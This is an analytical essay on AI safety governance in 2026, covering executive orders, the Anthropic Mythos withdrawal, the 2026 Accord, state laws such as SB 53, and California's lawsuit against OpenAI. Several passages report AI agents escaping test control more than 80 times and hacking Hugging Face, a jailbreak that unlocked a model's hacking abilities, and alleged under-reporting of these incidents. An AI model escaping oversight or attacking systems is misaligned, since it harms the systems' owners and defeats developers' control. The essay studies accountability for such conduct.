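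NIST's guidance was voluntary. In July 2024 it published advice on managing the risks of generative AI and on developing such models securely. It also published a guide to preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which was still a draft when the order ended.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their access agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, in August 2024. The institute then tested models from both companies before their release. These tests were also voluntary, but they let government scientists examine the models directly, whereas the compulsory reports gave the government the results of companies' own tests.

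The September proposal would have turned the one-off survey into a permanent system. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, each company would have had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including runs it planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing. The proposal left biological models to a separate survey.

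A company that decided in March to start a large training run in June would have notified the bureau by 15 April, and officials could have had detailed answers before the training began. But if the company had decided on 20 April and started in May, its next notification would not have been due until 15 July. Its detailed answers might then have arrived in mid-August, after three months of training, and it could have continued without anyone's permission.

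Quarterly reporting is useful for tracking large projects but much too slow for emergencies. If the same rule had applied to OpenAI in 2026, the first filing date after its staff investigated the agents' message board would have been 15 July, two days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. The proposal also did not separately require developers to report incidents, although the bureau could have asked about anything relevant to a model's safety.

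The comment period for the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to the bureau's survey rules, but eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists only sections 702.1 to 702.6.

### Reporting without a safety standard

The order looks very different depending on whether one judges it as a way to obtain information or as a way to make models safer:

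| | Reporting on a model | Making a model safe |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Companies above the thresholds, or planning to cross them, had to report | None |
| Detection | Commerce could demand records and inspect premises | Officials had no standard to check a model against |
| Authority | Commerce, with help from the courts | No power to delay or withdraw a model |
| Consequence | Court orders, and up to $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful failure | None |

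All four parts of enforcement existed for reporting, but none existed for safety. Detection of reporting violations depended on whether Commerce used its powers, and it hasn't said publicly whether it inspected any developer. The order let the government watch self-regulation more closely, but companies still chose their own tests, judged the results and decided whether to release the model.

The Commerce Department began a compulsory survey less than three months after President Biden signed the order, which is faster than most legislatures could pass a law. This speed matters because defenders of self-regulation often say that government is too slow for AI. Commerce could move that fast because it already had the legal power and a procedure for surveys, and because it asked companies for information they mostly had. Writing a sound safety standard is harder, and NIST had not finished its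 guide to managing misuse risk almost fifteen months after Biden signed the order.

The duty was also quick to create and quick to end. Before he won the 2024 election, Trump had promised to repeal the order, so companies had good reason to doubt that the September proposal would bind them. A statutory duty would have taken longer to create, but a new president couldn't have ended it alone.

This short trial does not show whether compulsory reporting makes developers more careful. Researchers would need to compare companies before and after they started reporting, or companies just above and just below the threshold, but hardly any company had a model above the general threshold, and the survey answers are secret. Short and Toffel's study of industrial facilities gives some reason to expect an effect, since companies there kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely.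 However, those regulators had watched the facilities for years, whereas AI developers had answered only one known survey.

The scores Wang and colleagues compiled can't settle the question either, because they cover only what companies had published, and the reports made under the order weren't public.

The voluntary testing outlasted the compulsory reporting. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier wrote that the leading developers were still giving their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. This counts in favour of voluntary cooperation, which didn't depend on the order. Ball and Frazier think developers have a strong interest in continuing, because a company that skipped government testing and then contributed to a wave of cyberattacks would get terrible publicity. That incentive is weaker for a less prominent company, or for one that expects its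 model to test badly.

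## What replaced the order after its revocation?

When President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, no new federal duty replaced its reporting requirement. Voluntary testing continued and later expanded. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

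By then the administration had become worried about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally capable in cybersecurity, which also made it dangerous if misused. Officials drafted an executive order that would reportedly have asked developers to share such models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House withdrew the draft on 21 May, after Trump reportedly objected that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

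### The 2026 order

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a three-step process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) first decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it. Finally, the developer and the government choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government may therefore see a model well before the public does.

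A developer can decline all of this. The two orders differ on almost every point:

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Those the NSA's director designates after classified tests |
| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of human control | Hacking |
| Developer's part | Had to report on training, security and red-team results | May give the government access to the model |
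| Timing | Before and during training | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Statute behind it | Defense Production Act | None named |
| Penalty for staying out | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful failure to report | None |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the order denies creating one |

Access to models under the 2026 order is more useful to the government than the 2023 reports, because officials can look for dangers a model's developer missed. But they get access late and only if the developer agrees. The order also focuses narrowly on hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

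The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could go undetected if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This was partly a legal necessity because, as Just Security points out, the order invokes no statute that could support such a requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created a framework for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

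The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This part carries penalties, but they come from existing criminal laws and are aimed mainly at hackers. The main federal computer crime law generally requires intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a developer whose agents escaped from a test.

The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order didn't mention any consequences for developers that didn't take part. It thought this might leave agencies room to create incentives for participating. The government's first major intervention came ten days after Trump signed the order.

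### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Export controls can apply to people inside the country because American rules may treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export.

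Anthropic argued that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so that evening. Both models returned on 1 July. The government did not publish the order at the time, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relied on Anthropic's description of it. However, an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, as reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

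The government seems to have acted because of a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says Amazon had apparently reported one, and officials believed it could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

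If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, there was a good case for acting quickly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) is very critical of the administration, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. The Commerce Department also moved quickly, as it had with its survey under the 2023 order, and took a leading model off the market in a day without a new law.

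Transformer and Anthropic both agree that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Transformer objects that officials used no formal tests and no agreed threshold for danger, and acted after customers had started using the models. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February over military uses of the company's AI, and was trying to label it a "supply chain risk", so outsiders couldn't tell how much the decision had to do with safety.

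Of the four parts of enforcement, the government had a body that could act and a very serious consequence. It also learned of the jailbreak, though apparently from another company rather than through inspections. A stated duty was clearly missing. No published rule specified how resistant to jailbreaks a model had to be, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what would keep Fable on the market.

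On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. OpenAI also said it didn't think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

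### The unpublished framework

The 2026 order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. The administration said it would not publish the text.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people familiar with the talks. They told Nolan that it covers models that are state of the art, pose a national-security risk, and are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself. The first two criteria had no clear definition. Companies should submit a model as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it.

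The limit on employees could be valuable because it covers internal use as well as release. But a review just before launch comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The framework doesn't appear to cover models with public weights. This spares their developers the review, but it also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has approved.

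The administration has a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them might help attackers and developers could train their models to do well on those particular tests. But this doesn't justify hiding which companies take part, how long a review lasts or how a developer can challenge a decision. The 2023 order kept companies' reports confidential but published the rules for who had to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable AI rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it.

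On 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to make them disclose the framework, the names of the companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, lists basic matters that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share them with foreign governments.

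### Is this a licensing system?

Conner argues that the government has in practice created a licensing system, a case he made at greater length in August for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He thinks the government's steps amount to licensing together, though none does alone. The administration decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He doubts that OpenAI felt free to refuse the government's request, because its rival's best models had just disappeared.

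Some people on the right agree. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary testing programme as, in practice, an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the August talks a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected something more burdensome than Biden's policy. Their agreement matters because these critics want quite different things from AI policy.

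To judge their claim, it helps to ask what happens to a developer that refuses:

- In a **voluntary system**, the developer may lose some goodwill or the benefits of taking part, but the government does not punish it.
- Under **enforcement**, the developer breaks a published rule and faces a known penalty, which it can challenge in court.
- Under **informal coercion**, the government punishes the developer although no published rule required it to agree.

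The June episode looks like informal coercion. If the official's account to Axios is right, the government asked Anthropic to pause, Anthropic did not, and the government then used a different law to get the result it wanted. OpenAI's case is less clear because, although Altman plainly disliked the request, nobody has shown that officials threatened the company. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid blame for a wave of cyberattacks.

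The evidence is weaker for a permanent licensing system, in which every developer would need permission for every release. The public record from June and July shows two interventions, and both ended within three weeks. Models with public weights seem to need no review, and there is no well-known case of the government punishing a company for ignoring the August framework. A more cautious conclusion is that the government has shown it can stop a model when it wants to, and that developers now have a strong reason to ask first. If they always ask and wait for an answer, the effect will be close to licensing, but outsiders can't check how often this happens while the framework is secret.

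Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy". Such a policy may make developers more careful, since losing a leading model for 19 days is expensive. But a developer that doesn't know the standard can't tell which safeguards to pay for. It may instead spend money on good relations with officials, which doesn't improve safety.

Secret rules also make favouritism easier. Conner imagines a president who lets one political party's organisation have a powerful model before an election but not the other's, or who approves a model from a company he has invested in while holding back a competitor's. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened. With published rules and written reasons, a court or a journalist could at least notice such favouritism.

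Courts offer limited protection against a permit system with no statute behind it, because they can act only if somebody sues. Just Security expected courts to block such a system quickly, but a developer that loses money every day and needs the same officials to approve its next model may prefer to comply.

Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a model, but he wants Congress to grant it openly and for limited periods, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. His position is close to those of Transformer and Anthropic itself.

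### The 2026 Accord

The calls for a slowdown in September led to the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, or the 2026 Accord, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. The executives signed for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

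1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
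4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

This improves on the 2023 commitments because the first layer covers training as well as public releases, and its wording on hacking closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. The external auditor is also new, since the earlier commitments only required companies to use some outside testers.

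The Accord's four layers resemble the way American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. The law requires much of this for public companies, but no law backs the Accord's layers. Company executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts, and a public body inspects the auditors.

In particular, it doesn't define how dangerous a model must be before the company has to stop, so a company could install all four layers and still release a model that its auditor thought unsafe. No agency checks whether the companies comply. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex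 models.

That remark is close to the usual defence of self-regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the Accord a qualified welcome on similar grounds. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and calls it "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also presented the Accord as a beginning, not "the only thing we will ever do".

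Critics doubt that the Accord will change the companies' incentives. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, whose harms fall on the public. The Accord may help with the race a little, because six competitors made the same promises on the same day. But each must still trust the others to keep their word, because the auditors report to each company's own board and not to its rivals.

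The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

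Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The deadlines make some breaches easier to spot, as the Seoul deadline did, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. But they are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Some companies may also have little to change. Anthropic, for instance, already uses an outside reviewer.

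The quality of the audits is also uncertain. An auditor in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) wants the Accord to include rules for auditors, because otherwise careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly.

### Could deception law enforce a pledge?

A voluntary promise may still have legal force if a company makes it to customers and it turns out to be false. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, so it might apply to safety pledges. According to its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must prove that the company said or omitted something that was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that this was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

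Suppose a developer claims on its website that it monitors every internal test of its most capable models, but internal emails show that it left half the tests unmonitored. The claim is specific and false. The FTC can legally demand the emails, so it could detect a breach that customers would never see. The FTC also usually presumes that an express claim is material, though the developer might reply that customers choose a model for its price and abilities and don't care about internal tests. The Accord itself weakens that reply, because it says companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public".

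The FTC would have a harder time bringing a case over most safety pledges. A promise to have "robust" controls is so vague that the agency would struggle to show it was false. A company that misses a deadline it set itself, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December, hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. And a company that openly rewrites its framework before acting against it, as several have done, may avoid making a false statement.

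The FTC has often used section 5 against broken promises in other areas. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it, and the company accepted a binding order in 2012. After the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated that order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. In 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv, which makes AI-based weapon scanners for schools, over allegedly false claims about what the scanners could detect.

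The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against a frontier developer for breaking a safety pledge. The investigation of OpenAI it opened in 2023 reportedly concerned data security and false statements about people, not the promises to the White House.

The Facebook case also shows how slow this route can be. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. With Facebook, seven years passed between the order and the penalty, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time. Members of the public can't sue under section 5 because only the FTC can enforce it, although many states have similar laws.

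The current administration also seems unlikely to encourage such a case. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI after the Accord, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball noticed. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC investigations to make sure they didn't unduly burden AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines. He may know better than most officials what the companies promised, but suing them could embarrass the administration that made the deal.

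Even an energetic FTC could only hold companies to what they had chosen to say. A developer that publishes precise promises gives the commission more to check than one that publishes vague promises or none. If the FTC enforced safety pledges strictly but no law required companies to make them, some companies would probably promise less.

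## Which AI safety laws can be enforced today?

California, New York and Illinois require each of the largest AI developers to write, publish and carry out a safety framework, and the state can seek a fine if a developer doesn't. These developers therefore can't avoid enforcement by promising nothing, as they could if only deception law applied. The European Union's AI Act differs by stating some safety duties directly.

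| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Frontier developers, with the same $500 million test for most duties | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
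| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test the riskiest models and reduce their risks |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit, but regulators can evaluate a model |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | European Commission |
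| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Use so far | No known penalty | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | No known fine |

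In early December 2026, authorities can enforce only the Californian and European laws. The three state laws are similar because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's. New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026.

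### How the state laws work

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics but leaves the content to the developer. The topics include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors, protects model weights, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

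California can seek up to $1 million from an AI developer that breaks a commitment in its own safety framework, so a developer that makes specific commitments takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Suppose developer A's framework says that outside biologists will test every new model before release, while developer B's says that it will consult outside experts where appropriate. If both release a model that no outsider has tested, California can seek the penalty from A, but B has probably not broken its commitment.

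Even so, SB 53 adds a good deal to a pledge. It binds companies that never signed one. The state can seek a penalty for a first violation, which the Federal Trade Commission generally can't do. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state doesn't have to prove that such a statement affected anyone's choice of product. A company can defend itself by showing that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

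Small slips can become violations too. When Anthropic finished a round of safety evaluations three days late in 2024, it only had to explain the delay. Today, California could sue a large developer for missing a deadline in its framework, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation is and would presumably be small.

The state also gets information that the 2023 commitments did not cover. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office it has chosen another reasonable schedule. As with the 2023 order's reports on red-teaming, a company can report less by assessing less, though its framework must at least describe how it assesses internal risks.

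Employees may be the state's best source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These provisions don't mention disclosures to journalists or independent researchers, which could matter in disputes like the one over the three employees OpenAI fired in October.

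### What the laws leave to the company

SB 53 still lets developers change their frameworks, and a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Developer A could therefore adopt B's looser wording on 1 March, release an untested model on 10 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. A court might hold A to the version on its website at release, but the statute doesn't clearly require this. A would also have to disclose at release how far outside evaluators were involved. Customers would then know that nobody had checked the model, but the state might have no violation to pursue.

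SB 53 doesn't require a company's justification to satisfy anyone. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training in February 2026, it could comply with this part of the law by publishing its reasons on time. A company can also leave its more demanding practices out of the document that the law enforces, as OpenAI has done by keeping its older framework separate. The reasons may be innocent, since a legal document has to be precise and a research team may want to experiment. But California can penalise a breach of the older framework only if that framework counts as part of the one the law requires.

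The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but earned little could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without being a "large" developer. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements, but it wouldn't need a framework. New York originally defined large developers by computation and adopted California's revenue test in the same amendment that cut the penalties.

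*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's basic design. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to verify it, so that lawmakers can write better rules later.

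This persuasively answers the worry that a legislature would choose the wrong biological test, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It doesn't require an outside audit or give California's officials a right to inspect a developer's tests. The public won't see the incident reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" but accept that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

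California nearly required AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety protocols. Amendments to SB 53 would have imposed this requirement from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Illinois' bill requires audits two years sooner. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The developer must give its auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted copies of documents it published with redactions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An auditor could discover that developer A's outside biologists never came, but would have little to discover at developer B. Another law firm, Cooley, describes a broader shift from disclosure to verification in *Illinois SB 315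 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The shift is slow, though. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Illinois' framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028.

### The European approach

The EU's AI Act depends less on what a company chooses to promise. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and its strictest duties cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test, so the strictest duties can also apply to a well-funded start-up with little revenue.

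Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by red-teaming, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and attack. A developer that did no red-teaming would break the law even if its own framework did not require any. In the earlier example, developer B would at least have to show that it had tested its model, though not necessarily with outside biologists.

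The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Much of that detail is in a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply. The code asks them to write safety frameworks, so European regulation also relies on documents that developers draft themselves. But the Act still applies to developers that refuse to sign the code, including Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

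The European Commission also has powers that no American state has. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. That last power is the closest thing to a stop order in the four laws. The Commission could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California, New York or Illinois. Whether either fine would deter a developer depends on how much it gains by breaking the rule.

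These powers are largely untested because the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. The Act is also designed mainly for models that companies offer on the European market, so it is not well suited to a model that a developer in San Francisco keeps for its own use, such as the one that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

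On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws that are much broader than SB 53. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. The case is therefore not the first big test of SB 53 that it might have been, but SB 53 could still come into it indirectly, because a practice can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute.

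Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported two months earlier that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. The definitions in SB 53 help explain the problem. A developer has to report four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this causes death or injury
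- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face incident, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The last definition comes closest to covering the incident, but lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely escaped its notice, and over an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception. A broader definition would not have been enough by itself, because developers have 15 days to report unless someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI's staff investigated the agents' message board on 27 June, the report would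 have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already attacking Hugging Face.

SB 53 might also apply because the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". California can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks a policy in its published framework, even if no reportable incident follows. SB 53 doesn't make a policy binding if it exists only in an internal manual. OpenAI's statements about its safeguards might also fall under the law's ban on misleading statements, but only if they concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with its framework.

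The Unfair Competition Law avoids most of these difficulties. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

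California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. The penalty would be only $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, but it could be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. The orders may affect OpenAI's future conduct more than the money, since a judge could require particular safeguards in its tests.

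OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the Attorney General on industry-wide standards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems, which gives some support to his complaint that OpenAI was singled out. It does less to answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests, on which the court has not yet ruled.

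The case also shows how hard detection is, even for a state that can demand documents. Bonta announced an investigation in September, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, while OpenAI describes its cooperation as constructive. Four months after the break-in, the state was still arguing about access to basic facts.

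General laws like these are useful because a legislature doesn't have to predict each new danger. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT to children and other users. However, nuisance law doesn't specify how well a developer must isolate a test or how closely it must monitor agents. A judge may settle that only after an accident, and perhaps only for one company. Of the four parts of enforcement, California has an authority and a consequence, but the duty is vague and detection has been slow.

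### The bills in Congress

No federal statute sets comparable safety duties, and Congress debated for much of 2026 whether a federal law should replace the state ones. In June two House members, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among its sponsors, would require large developers to undergo independent audits, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

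By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The June draft would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of these bills would.

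They differ in how much they would decide in advance:

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. It would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a true licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers didn't intend. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

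Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to satisfy the government before releasing a model to customers. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also give developers a published standard, which they lacked in June when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. The FRONTIER Act's power to block models might not fully solve that problem, because developers can't easily tell how to avoid a block if no binding standard defines what is safe enough.

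None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

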